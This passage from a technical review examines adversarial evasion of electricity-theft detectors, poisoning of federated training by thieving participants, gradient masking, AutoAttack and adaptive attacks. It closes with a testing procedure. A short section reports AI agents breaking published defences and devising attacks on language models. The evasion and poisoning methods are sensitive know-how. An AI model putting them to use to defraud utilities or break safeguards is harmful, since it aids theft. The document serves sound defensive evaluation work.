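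### Federated adversarial training

In all these defences, one organisation holds the training data and runs the training. Detailed meter readings reveal when people are at home, so some researchers prefer federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to the participants, who train it on their own data and return the updated weights. The server then combines them, usually by averaging.

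Federated models may need a defence more than others. *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) found that attacks harmed federated models more than centrally trained ones. Even weak projected gradient descent attacks lowered accuracy by over 10%, and the method did more damage than FGSM. The study covered anomalies in energy use in general, so the size of the effect may differ for theft.

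Adversarial training is easy to add to this scheme in principle. Each participant attacks their own theft rows, labels the results as theft and includes them in local training. Bondok, Mahmoud and colleagues (2023), in *Novel Evasion Attacks Against Adversarial Training Defense for Smart Grid Federated Learning*, report that this countered evasion attacks effectively when every participant was honest. They studied the undefended classifiers both when participants' data were alike and when they differed. Differing data are more realistic when the participants are individual customers, since a retired couple and a bakery use electricity at different times.

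But the participants in this study are customers, and some customers steal. A thief who takes part in the training has a motive to leave the shared detector weak, and the server can't see what data the thief trained on. Bondok and colleagues tested three kinds of sabotage. The names describe two of them fairly well:

- *No-Adversarial-Sample-Training*: the participant leaves out the adversarial samples and trains only on ordinary data.
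- *False-Labeling*: the participant makes the adversarial samples but gives them the wrong label, which teaches the model to accept them as normal.
- *Distillation*: the participant presumably trains the local model to copy the outputs of another model that is easy to evade, and so passes on its weaknesses. Distillation serves here as a means of attack, whereas Zhang et al. tested it as a defence.

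Adversarial training failed under these attacks, which are a form of poisoning meant to make evasion possible later.

The earlier detector with four readings shows how sabotage works. It flags a row when the total reported consumption is below a constant, initially 3. Suppose every participant has the same three rows: a theft row of 2 kWh, the altered theft row of 3.2 kWh and an honest household's 3.3 kWh. An honest participant's update raises the constant by 0.131, which moves the detector towards catching the altered row. A participant who leaves out the altered row lowers the constant by 0.078, and one who labels it normal lowers it by 0.202.

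With ten participants and a plain average, four who use false labels are enough to cancel the work of the six honest ones. Seven are needed if they only leave out the adversarial samples. If the server doesn't limit the size of updates, a single saboteur can do the same damage by sending one many times larger than the others.

This would be hard to detect at the server. Even if every participant labelled the altered row as normal, the constant would fall only to 2.798. The detector would still catch the unaltered theft and clear the honest household, so a test on ordinary data would not reveal a problem.

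### The 2025 reply to sabotage

In *Securing Smart Grid Federated Learning Against Advanced Evasion Attacks* (2025), Bondok, Badr and colleagues begin with another form of sabotage, in which malicious participants make their adversarial samples with different techniques from those the honest participants use. This significantly increased the success of attacks. It is harder to spot than leaving samples out, because the saboteur appears to follow the procedure. A saboteur might, for example, make samples that are too easy. In the four-reading example, a participant who added only 0.05 kWh to each reading and labelled the row correctly would raise the constant by 0.051, which is in the right direction but less than half as much as an honest update would raise it.

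The proposed defence has three parts: adversarial training, ensemble learning and median-based filtering. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, so a sample that exploits a flaw in one may not fool the rest. Median-based filtering limits the influence of unusual updates. With six honest participants and four who falsify labels, the average change to the constant is about −0.002, but the median is still 0.131. The size of a saboteur's update also stops mattering, because an extreme value moves the median no further than a slightly low one. Bondok and colleagues may apply the median differently, for example by discarding updates far from it, but the idea is similar.

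They report that the combination strengthened the models against evasion. The abstract gives no figures for this, so it doesn't show how much each part contributed or how many saboteurs the defence can withstand. A median fails once saboteurs are in the majority. It can also discard useful information when participants' data differ, because an honest participant with unusual customers may send an unusual update. Some federated systems encrypt the updates so that the server can read only their sum, to keep it from inferring anything about individual participants. Such a server can't compute a median without additional techniques, so protecting against sabotage may mean giving up some of the privacy that federated learning was chosen to provide.

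The risk of sabotage also depends on who trains the model. The 2025 abstract presents federated learning as a way for utilities with too little data to cooperate without sharing it. A utility has little reason to weaken a detector it will use itself, although a corrupt employee might have one. The risk is much greater when thousands of customers train the model through their own meters, as in the 2023 study, because anyone planning to steal could join.

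The table collects what the abstracts report. The last column lists what each abstract omits, other than the false alarm rate after retraining, which none of them gives.

| Study | Detector | Under attack, before the defence | After the defence | Left open in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alkuwari and colleagues | ConvLSTM | 17% accuracy, for conventional models | 95.12% of adversarial samples detected | The ConvLSTM's own result before retraining; a newly trained attacker |
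| El-Toukhy and colleagues | Double deep Q-networks | Attack succeeds 92.92–99.96% of the time | Attack probably succeeds 1.80–9.20% of the time | Results of the cross-tests with FGSM; a newly trained attacker |
| Nirmal and Patil | Convolutional network with AdaBoost | Accuracy falls from 96.35% to 89.23% | Probably 97% accuracy on adversarial samples | Which defence they used; a new attack on the defended detector |
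| Zhang et al. | Six theft detectors | No figure | Accuracy rises by 16.26% with adversarial training | The starting accuracy; which samples they trained on |
| Bondok and colleagues (2023) | Federated classifier | Vulnerable, no figure | Effective with honest participants, fails under sabotage | The size of both effects; the number of saboteurs needed |
| Bondok and colleagues (2025) | Federated ensemble | Sabotage makes attacks more successful, no figure | More robust, no figure | The contribution of each part; the number of saboteurs it withstands |

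## Detectors trained only on normal consumption

A theft classifier can learn from adversarial samples because the developer labels them as theft, but an anomaly detector has no theft class. If a developer added evasion samples to an auto-encoder's training set, the auto-encoder would learn to reconstruct them as well as it reconstructs normal consumption, so it would not flag them.

*XAI-Based Accurate Anomaly Detector That Is Robust Against Black-Box Evasion Attacks* concludes that adversarial training is unsuitable for anomaly detectors because it is primarily a method for two-class detectors. Madabhushi and Dewri (2025), in *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training*, adapted it to anomaly detectors and report large gains for two of the three networks they tried. The objection is right about naive adversarial training, but there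 are ways around it.

### Adversarial training without examples of theft

Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, wrote the attack on an auto-encoder in a form that shows what is missing. If *x̂* is the reconstruction of the input *x*, the attacker raises

*L* = *y* · ‖*x̂* − *x*‖₂

where *y* is 1 for normal inputs and −1 for anomalies. For a theft row, raising *L* means lowering the reconstruction error, which is evasion. For an honest row, it means increasing the error until the detector raises a false alarm. A developer who has only honest rows can only use *y* = 1, so the detector trains against attempts to cause false alarms, which most thieves have no reason to make.

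This training may still help against theft indirectly. An auto-encoder sometimes reconstructs anomalies well because the anomalies share features with normal data. *ARAE* (2020) describes an auto-encoder that was trained adversarially on only images of the digit 8. Given a 1, it produced an 8, so the reconstruction error was large. But Lo and colleagues found that common defences for classifiers, including several built on adversarial training, had limited effect on detectors of this kind. They instead combined adversarial training with a change to the auto-encoder's internal representation.

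*ARTA* (Hojjati and Armanfard, 2026) applied the idea to time series. A generator tries to raise the anomaly score by replacing selected time steps with the series' average, and the detector trains to keep the score low on both the original and the altered series. On a 0-to-1 measure that combines precision and recall, the detector averaged 0.40 over ten datasets, compared with 0.23 without the generator. The robustness tests added noise to the data but did not include an attacker trying to hide an anomaly. This training could even make a detector worse at catching electricity theft, because it would learn to accept readings replaced with their mean, which is one of the six standard ways to simulate theft.

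A more direct solution is to supply the missing class. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) generated artificial outliers and adversarially trained a classifier to separate them from normal images. They found that the outliers need to be varied and close to the normal data. Their theoretical argument for closeness can be illustrated with theft detection. Suppose a detector uses a single number that averages 0 on honest days and 4 on theft days, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and a thief can lower the number by 0.5. If the simulated theft also averages 4, the best boundary is halfway, at 2, and the detector misses 6.7% of the attacked theft days. If the simulated theft is farther from normal, averaging 6, the boundary moves to 3 and the detector misses 30.9%.

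The solution turns the anomaly detector into a theft classifier, so the detector may lose some of its advantage on theft that nobody has simulated. The loss is smaller if the developer already planned to use simulated theft to set the threshold.

### A forecast as the missing label

Detectors that forecast consumption can also undergo adversarial training without theft labels, because the correct answer for every input is the next reading, which is already in the data. The developer can alter the input and train the network to forecast the true next reading anyway.

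Madabhushi and Dewri's detectors forecast a household's next reading from the last 60, which in their main dataset is one hour of readings at one-minute intervals. The anomaly score is

*s*ₜ = |forecastₜ − observedₜ| / average of all earlier forecast errors

and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. They tested three networks: a feed-forward network with a single layer of 100 units, an LSTM, and a CNN-LSTM, which passes the readings through convolutional layers before an LSTM layer. All three trained on two years of data from one household.

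The attacker in this study takes over water heaters, air conditioners and car chargers in many homes and switches them on together to destabilise the grid, not to steal electricity. The meters report accurately, and an attack appears as a surge in real consumption. The attacker knows nothing about the detector and doesn't adjust the surges to evade it. For testing, Madabhushi and Dewri added a constant amount between 1 and 100 kW to randomly chosen minutes covering 5% to 100% of the data, which gave 2,000 combinations of size and frequency.

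The networks failed on many of these attacks because their forecasts followed the surges. Suppose a household uses 1 kW and the attacker adds 10 kW in nine minutes out of ten. A network that relies on recent readings soon forecasts about 11 kW. The attacked minutes then match the forecast and pass, while the occasional normal minute differs from it by 10 kW and triggers an alarm. *On the Impact of Model Tolerance in Power Grid Anomaly Detection Systems* (Madabhushi and Dewri, 2022), an earlier study of the same three designs, found that no threshold solved this. The feed-forward network almost never detected six of nine classes of attack with a high threshold, and it raised too many false alarms with a low one.

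The feed-forward network was also the best forecaster on normal data, with a root mean squared error of 0.099, compared with 0.114 for the LSTM and 0.145 for the CNN-LSTM. The CNN-LSTM was the worst forecaster but the hardest to mislead. The feed-forward network follows the latest readings closely, which probably explains both its accuracy and how easily it is misled.

### Altering the last reading

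For adversarial training, Madabhushi and Dewri altered 5% of the training inputs. They changed only the last of the 60 readings, by 4 to 13 kW, about what a high-powered appliance draws. The target remained the true next reading. Their version of FGSM is

*x*′ₜ₋₁ = *x*ₜ₋₁ − ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to *x*ₜ₋₁)

with any negative result set to zero. The minus sign reverses the usual rule, so the last reading moves in the direction that lowers the forecast error. They made the same change to BIM and PGD. Their reasoning is that the dangerous input for a forecaster is one that it adapts to, so that the attack looks normal.

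The reversed sign probably does not have its intended effect. A gradient describes only small changes, and 4 kW is a large change for most households. If a simple forecaster repeats the last reading, and that reading is 0.8 kW when the true next one is 1 kW, the error is 0.2 kW. Stepping against the gradient raises the last reading. Raising it by 0.2 kW would make the forecast perfect, but raising it by 6 kW produces a forecast of 6.8 kW and an error of 5.8 kW. If the last reading had been 1.2 kW, the same rule would have lowered it to zero, with an error of 1 kW. With the usual sign, the 0.8 kW reading would drop to zero and the 1.2 kW reading would surge. With either sign, the network trains on a mixture of surges and zeros in the last position, all with ordinary targets.

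Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, used true targets with the usual sign. They trained a forecaster of hourly electricity use on inputs altered to increase its error without setting off an alarm. On three other datasets, for traffic, river flow and births, the same kind of training reduced the average error under attack by 3% to 16%. These results show that this kind of training can have some benefit without reversing the sign. Because Anand and Pappas wanted accurate forecasts and did not report detection rates, their results don't establish which sign is better for a detector.

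Madabhushi and Dewri also replaced the mean squared error with the sum of squared errors to give the altered samples more weight. This can't have worked, because the sum multiplies every sample's contribution by the same number. Their optimiser, Adam, largely cancels out such rescaling.

### Detection and false alarms

The table gives results for a later year of data from the same household the networks were trained on. Each cell shows the detection rate followed by the false alarm rate. Frequent, low-power attacks affect more than 70% of minutes and add less than 20 kW. In ramp attacks, the added power rises step by step.

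| Network | Training | Frequent, low-power attacks | All constant surges | All ramp attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Ordinary | 28.4% / 85.1% | 55.3% / 48.4% | 51.5% / 49.2% |
| | FGSM | 89.2% / 3.3% | 98.6% / 5.0% | 79.6% / 5.5% |
| | BIM | 89.1% / 3.1% | 98.5% / 5.1% | 79.6% / 5.5% |
| | PGD | 89.8% / 2.4% | 98.6% / 4.6% | 81.4% / 5.0% |
| LSTM | Ordinary | 50.0% / 52.2% | 51.4% / 44.1% | 52.4% / 45.5% |
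| | FGSM | 94.2% / 4.9% | 95.1% / 12.2% | 86.0% / 14.5% |
| | BIM | 92.9% / 4.5% | 45.2% / 18.7% | 44.0% / 20.4% |
| | PGD | 69.1% / 49.7% | 55.7% / 38.7% | 52.4% / 33.0% |
| CNN-LSTM | Ordinary | 61.3% / 35.9% | 96.4% / 5.9% | 79.8% / 7.9% |
| | FGSM | 63.1% / 41.4% | 96.1% / 5.3% | 81.3% / 7.5% |
| | BIM | 63.0% / 41.3% | 96.2% / 5.3% | 81.3% / 7.5% |
| | PGD | 66.2% / 36.2% | 96.3% / 5.3% | 81.0% / 7.5% |

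The frequent, low-power attacks are the most informative, because four-fifths of the surge sizes in the full test are above 20 kW and a utility could catch those with a fixed limit on household consumption. On the harder attacks, the feed-forward network went from by far the worst of the three to well ahead of the CNN-LSTM. The paper's key findings list the feed-forward network's false alarm rate after training as 30%. This is almost certainly a typo for 3%, since the detailed results for all three training methods are between 2.4% and 3.3%.

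The LSTM improved a lot with FGSM and much less with PGD. With BIM, it improved on the frequent, low-power attacks but got worse overall because it missed large surges. One possible reason is that an iterative attack with small steps can do what the reversed sign was meant to do. In the example with the simple forecaster, the attack would stop near 1 kW, where the forecast is already correct and there is little to learn. But the feed-forward network did equally well with all three methods, so this can't be the whole explanation.

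The feed-forward and LSTM networks showed similar patterns on data from a household in Mexico and another in Norway. The gains were smaller when Madabhushi and Dewri trained new models on three months of data and tested them on the following month. Over eleven such periods, FGSM training raised average precision (the share of alarms that are correct) from 48% to 60% for the feed-forward network and from 59% to 77% for the LSTM, while the CNN-LSTM stayed at 89%.

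The false alarm rates need more caution than the detection rates, because the attacks in the test data can lower them. The score divides each error by the average of earlier errors, and frequent surges make that average large. Suppose 10 kW surges occur in nine minutes out of ten and a retrained network doesn't predict them. The average error is about 9 kW, so an attacked minute scores 10/9, or 1.11, which exceeds the threshold of 0.92. A normal minute with an error of 0.5 kW scores 0.06, far below the threshold.

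During a quiet month, the average error would be far smaller, and the same 0.5 kW could set off an alarm. Madabhushi and Dewri set the feed-forward network's threshold at the 80th percentile of its scores on attack-free validation data, so a fifth of those ordinary minutes scored higher, equivalent to 288 alarms a day. Retraining may have changed this rate, but the 3% from the attacked data doesn't show the new rate.

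### Worst-case search or a simpler lesson

To save computation, Madabhushi and Dewri also altered the training inputs without using gradients, adding a random 4 to 13 kW to the last reading in 5% of them. The feed-forward network improved nearly as much as it did with the gradient methods, so searching for the worst change seems to have contributed little for that network. This fits the example above, in which the gradient only determines which inputs get a surge and which get a zero.

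Adversarial training may simply teach the models not to rely on the last reading. The CNN-LSTM results support this, because that model hardly followed surges before the training and hardly gained from it. When the injected power rose from 1 to 50 kW, the feed-forward network's forecasts climbed to 50 kW and the LSTM's to about 14 kW, but the CNN-LSTM's reached only about 8 kW. After adversarial training, the first two models' forecasts stayed under 5 kW and the CNN-LSTM's range did not change.

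The retrained feed-forward networks had apparently learned something broader than ignoring the last reading. In one test, the attack added 12 kW from three to six in the morning. After the first hour, all 60 inputs were too high, so a network that ignored only the last reading and relied on the other 59 should have forecast the surge. The retrained networks resisted it, perhaps because they had learned to keep every forecast within the household's usual range. That would help against surges of any length, although a developer could get much the same effect by capping the forecasts.

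Searching for adversarial alterations may matter more for other networks. Training with random alterations helped the LSTM less than training with FGSM did, and left it unable to detect a 100 kW surge in about 80% of the data. It made the CNN-LSTM worse. In Hojjati and Armanfard's experiments, a fixed generator that didn't respond to the detector raised the average score from 0.23 to 0.29, about a third of the gain from the adaptive one. A random baseline takes little compute, and anyone who credits a gain to adversarial training should report one.

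### Gradual attacks and low forecasts

Ramp attacks reduced detection by 15 to 19 percentage points for most of the networks that had done well on constant surges, as the table shows. The loss was small when attacks were rare, but it reached 33 points for the feed-forward network with PGD training on the Mexican household when attacks covered 80% to 100% of the data. The CNN-LSTM lost 30 points in the same range without adversarial training, so the weakness is not a side effect of that training.

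Madabhushi and Dewri explain that small steps are hard to tell from normal fluctuations. The score probably also makes them harder to detect. Suppose the added power rises from 1 to 10 kW in ten one-minute steps, and 90% of minutes are under attack. If the attack doesn't affect the forecasts at all, the average error is about 5 kW, and a minute needs an error of about 4.6 kW to exceed the threshold. The first four minutes of every ramp therefore pass, even with the best possible forecasts. Madabhushi and Dewri suggest that future detectors measure the total increase over a period, which would catch a ramp even if each step is too small to notice.

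All three networks also tended to forecast too little after adversarial training. When consumption surges, a low forecast widens the gap between forecast and reported consumption, which helps to detect this kind of attack. It also causes false alarms when a household really does use more, as Madabhushi and Dewri acknowledge. Low forecasts make theft harder to detect, because they narrow the gap when a household underreports. If a household uses 2 kW and reports 1 kW, the gap is 1 kW with a forecast of 2 kW, but only 0.4 kW with a forecast of 1.4 kW.

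A thief who halves every reading poses a more basic problem for this type of detector. Within an hour, all 60 inputs are false, and a forecast based on them will be roughly half the true consumption. Because that forecast matches the false readings, the detector might detect the start of the theft but miss the rest. A developer could try lowering many of the input readings during training while keeping the true consumption as the target. But with only an hour of readings, the network couldn't distinguish a thief from a household that had used less. It would need a longer history, from before the thief began falsifying the readings, or information that the thief doesn't control.

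## Testing the retrained detector

A good score on the adversarial samples that fooled the old detector is weak evidence that the retrained one is robust. Those samples are the easiest test to run, but they target weaknesses that the retrained detector may no longer have, as in the malware experiment with a retrained generator.

Suppose a detector accepts any day with an evening reading of at least 1 kWh. The lowest-consumption day that passes has one reading of 1 kWh and 47 zeros. After training on such days, the detector also flags any day with more than 40 zeros, so it catches all the saved samples. A new attack replaces the zeros with 0.01 kWh, which raises the daily total from 1 to 1.47 kWh, and passes every time. Testing on saved samples held out of training would not reveal this weakness, because they have the same 47 zeros.

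Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete and with knowledge of it. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new attack. Athalye and colleagues compare attacking the final defence to evaluating a model on its test data.

An attack newly generated against the retrained detector can still be too weak to test it properly. In one experiment in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, a network that classifies handwritten digits was trained on a single-step attack with a random start. It was over 90% accurate against that attack, but only 18% accurate against 20-step projected gradient descent (PGD).

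### Gradient masking

A network masks its gradients when adversarial samples still exist but the gradients no longer lead an attacker to them. In the earlier example with four readings, a thief reports 2 kWh in total and can raise or lower each reading by 0.3 kWh. Suppose that after retraining, the theft score is 1.0 at a total of 2 kWh, rises to 1.2 at 2.1 kWh, then falls steadily to −0.2 at 3.2 kWh, where the detector accepts the row.

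At 2 kWh, the gradient points toward lower readings, so the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) lowers all four, and the detector catches the result. PGD with small steps gets stuck just below 2 kWh. But an attack that starts at 2.3 kWh is already past the bump and follows the falling score to 3.2 kWh, where it passes. A saved sample with that total would also pass, so saved samples are worth including in a test, but not as the whole test.

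*Ensemble Adversarial Training* documents this effect in the ImageNet classifier that Kurakin and colleagues trained on single-step samples. The table compares the classifier's error rates with those of an ordinary network of the same design. Both misclassified 22% of unaltered images.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| One step, white-box | 69.6% | 26.6% |
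| One step, transferred from a different network | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| One random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

As expected, the white-box attack did more damage than the transferred attack to the ordinary network, but it did less damage to the adversarially trained one. A random step followed by a gradient step also did more damage to the trained network than two gradient steps, so near the original image, moving at random worked better than following the gradient.

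The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, so the attack had gradients to follow, but they led it in the wrong direction. Training made the network more resistant to the attack and also weakened the samples the attack produced. Samples made against the trained network gave an undefended third network an error of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for samples made against the ordinary network.

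The paper's remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds samples made against other, fixed networks, whose gradients the new network can't distort. The researchers then tested the new network with 20 attacks transferred from networks that had played no part in the training. The worst caused an error rate of 34.0%, down from 40.8% with single-step training alone. White-box attacks with several steps or a random start worked about as well as before. For a theft detector, the method might help against a thief with a substitute model, but not against an insider.

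### Attacks on published defences

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that a defence causes by design. They examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits on the attacker specified in each defence's paper.

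When a defence contained a step with no useful gradient, they ran the step normally but used a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient. When a defence changed its input at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

The first technique could matter for meter readings. If a detector rounds readings to the nearest 0.1 kWh, a tiny change to a reading usually doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't change the readings. The tester can keep the rounding when calculating the score but ignore it when calculating the gradient.

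Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences whose claimed robustness Athalye and colleagues could not refute. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained this way, kept 47% accuracy with a budget of 0.031 on a 0-to-1 scale. The other defence, a variant of adversarial training, had a weaker robustness claim, with about 15% accuracy at half that budget.

Adversarial training with a weak attack did not make thermometer encoding robust. This defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, below the 47% of adversarial training without the encoding. The developers' own results had suggested that their white-box attack was weak, because samples transferred from another network lowered accuracy to 67%, even though the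 white-box attack should have been stronger.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack is failing for the wrong reason. The right-hand column applies them to theft.

| Warning sign | Why it shouldn't happen |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat many-step attacks | With the same budget and full access, more steps should find rows at least as good |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | An attacker who knows the detector can also use every black-box method |
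| An unlimited budget leaves some attacks unsuccessful | The thief could send an honest day that the detector is known to accept |
| Random sampling finds adversarial samples that gradients miss | Following a useful gradient should work better than guessing |
| A larger budget doesn't increase success | Every row allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed |

The first sign applies only to white-box attacks. In black-box attacks, one-step samples often transfer better than many-step ones, as FGSM samples did in Li and colleagues' tests, and this needn't indicate gradient masking. A detector that shows none of the five signs isn't necessarily robust, since Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case.

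### AutoAttack

Researchers often test a defence with PGD alone and choose the settings themselves, so a poor choice can make the defence look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks with fixed settings into a standard test called AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss. It begins with large steps, halves them when progress slows, and resumes from the best point found so far.
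- Auto-PGD with a loss based on the differences between the network's raw scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients.

Under AutoAttack, an input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

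Three CIFAR-10 results show why the mixture matters. The k-winners-take-all network is designed to destroy useful gradients by keeping only the largest values in each layer and setting the rest to zero.

| Accuracy | Mądry and colleagues' network | A network by Pang et al. | k-winners-take-all network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 87.14% | 93.52% | 79.28% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 89.48% | 39.99% |
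| Auto-PGD, score differences | 44.28% | 0.00% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 0.00% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 35.82% | 20.44% |
| All four combined | 44.04% | 0.00% | 18.50% |
| Reported in the original paper | 47.04% | 31.4% | 52.4% |

A developer who had tried only the first attack would have thought the second network was twice as robust as the first, but it had no robustness. The random search was the most effective attack against the k-winners-take-all network, which is the second warning sign.

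AutoAttack is a common robustness test for image classifiers. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the RobustBench leaderboard uses it to rate more than 120 models. It won't run on a theft detector without changes, because its second loss function divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and a detector with two labels has no third score. AutoAttack also limits how much the meter readings can change, but it doesn't limit the electricity bill they produce.

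To solve the first problem, the tester can directly lower the theft score minus the normal score. With two labels, this gives the same sign-based steps as the cross-entropy loss, but it still works when the detector is so confident that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. To solve the second, the tester has to make each attack obey the constraints on readings and the bill.

### Adaptive attacks

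Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. They note that developers can evaluate their defences poorly even when they try to follow the guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

Adaptive attacks can be inadequate too. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used known techniques to get past thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had already faced adaptive attacks from their own developers. The developers commonly made the mistake of reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Several of the defences, when combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak.

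Tramèr and colleagues' successful attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Much of the work was choosing a quantity to optimise that corresponds to success. Suppose a utility runs two detectors and raises an alarm if either score is above zero. An attack that lowers the sum of the scores might settle on a row with scores of −5 and 1, which sum to −4 but still raise the alarm. Lowering the larger score avoids this, because both detectors accept the row exactly when the larger score is at or below zero.

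For the same reason, the attack should cover everything the utility will use. If the system flags customers only after three suspicious days, the tester should attack a run of days. If it compares readings with a neighbourhood meter, the test should include that comparison. Otherwise, the result describes only one component, which may be weaker or stronger than the whole system.

### AI agents as testers

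Evaluation remains difficult after more than a decade of research. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe even robustness to small, bounded changes as largely unsolved and find that many evaluations still lack rigour. They argue that language models have made the problem harder, because it is hard to define a harmful answer or to search for the worst prompt. Theft detectors are easier to evaluate in both respects. A row either passes or doesn't, the bill is a number, and gradients can guide the search if the detector is a neural network. But Rando and colleagues point out that robustness within a fixed budget is necessary but not sufficient for security.

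AI agents can now do some of the testing. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) asked agents built on language models to break published defences of image classifiers. They counted a defence as broken if the attack cut accuracy to less than half its value on unaltered images. Their best combination of agents broke 37% of the defences in real research code and 87% of those rewritten as teaching exercises. The strongest single model they name on the real code, Claude Opus 4, broke 30%.

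In an earlier version of the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues had the agents work in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, try one gradient step, then try many. The agent using the most successful model at that time completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 real implementations. Most failures therefore came before the agent had a working attack, so they are weak evidence of how robust those defences were. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of one software library.

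Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. The agents' results already cast doubt on that, and agents have improved a great deal since. In *Claudini*, agents devised new attacks on language models that outperformed existing methods. Agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the first version of the benchmark, so a utility could reasonably give one its detector's code and ask it to find cheap rows that pass. The utility could easily verify any rows the agent found, but a failure to find any would be weak evidence that the detector is robust, particularly if the agent never got the code to run properly.

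### A procedure for theft detectors

A test that takes these problems into account could go as follows.

1. **Hold out whole customers.** Keep all of a test customer's days out of training. Li and colleagues split daily records at random, which gave an average of about 36 days per customer, with around 29 in training and seven in the test. A network could do well on such a test partly by recognising familiar households.
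2. **Fix the false alarm rate.** Set the threshold on honest days from a separate group of customers, then leave it alone. Two of Li and colleagues' feed-forward networks had almost the same accuracy, but one caught about 88% of simulated theft with 14.01% false alarms and the other about 84% with 10.01%, so their detection rates aren't directly comparable.
3. **Check the attack code.** Run the attacks on an ordinary, undefended detector first. If they fail there, the code probably has a fault.
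4. **Attack the new detector with several methods.** Use PGD with many steps and random starts, a search for the smallest change, and a random search without gradients. Add samples from substitute detectors, including one retrained in the same way, and the old saved samples.
5. **Look for the warning signs.** If any appear, repair the attack and run it again. Increase the number of steps and starts until the results stop changing.
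6. **Count the worst case.** Treat a theft day as missed if any valid attack on it succeeded.
7. **Find the smallest bill that evades detection.** Report it alongside the customer's honest bill.
8. **Repeat the attacks after every change.** A new threshold counts as a change, even if the network's weights stay the same.

A competition described in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* shows why the sixth step matters. The winning defence was 95.3% accurate on average over all the attacks other teams submitted, but only 11.8% accurate against some of them. Another defence was at least 53.6% accurate against every attack. Because a thief can choose which attack to use, choosing a defence by its average accuracy would mean choosing the wrong one.

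*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes attacks that do the most damage within a fixed limit on the size of the change from attacks that seek the smallest change needed to fool the model. The seventh step is an attack of the second kind, except that it minimizes the thief's bill instead of the size of the change.

With a flat tariff, the tester can find this bill by repeatedly halving a range. Suppose an attack finds a passing row when it may report up to 16 kWh or 8 kWh, but fails when the limit is 4 kWh. The tester next tries 6 kWh. If the attack succeeds at 6 kWh but fails when rerun at 8 kWh, the attack is faulty, because the row that passed at 6 kWh is also allowed at 8 kWh.

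The result is an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest successful theft, since a better attack might find a cheaper row. If a detector uses one model for all customers and judges each day separately, any customer could send the same cheap row, so the lowest passing total matters as well as the average.

### One detector, two results

The following numbers are invented. A utility has retrained its detector and fixed the false alarm rate at 5%. It tests the detector on 1,000 theft days from held-out customers, whose honest consumption averages 30 kWh a day. All the attacks start from these theft days and meet the same constraints.

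| Attack | Theft days that evade detection | Detection rate | Lowest daily total that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved samples made against the old detector | 30 | 97% | 21 kWh |
| FGSM on the new detector | 90 | 91% | 17 kWh |
| PGD, 10 steps from the original row | 60 | 94% | 18 kWh |
| Samples from a substitute retrained in the same way | 280 | 72% | 11 kWh |
| Random search without gradients | 450 | 55% | 8 kWh |
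| PGD, 500 steps and 20 random starts | 610 | 39% | 4 kWh |
| Any of the above | 700 | 30% | 4 kWh |

The short PGD attack was evidently getting stuck, since FGSM did better than it and two black-box methods did better than both. A developer who stopped after the first row would report a detection rate of 97% and conclude that a thief had to pay for at least 70% of an average day's consumption. Fresh attacks with FGSM and short PGD would also make the detector seem strong.

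With more steps and random starts, PGD finds a day of readings totaling 4 kWh that passes the detector, about 13% of the average honest day's total. The other attacks get past the detector on 90 theft days where this stronger PGD fails, which lowers the detection rate from 39% to 30%. The detector and its false alarm rate are the same in every row of the table.

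## Attacks and customers not seen in training

The utility in that example tested its detector thoroughly, but only against thieves who stayed within limits the developers had set, and only on households from the training dataset. Thieves can ignore those limits, and households elsewhere or a few years later may use electricity differently.

### Robustness to one kind of change

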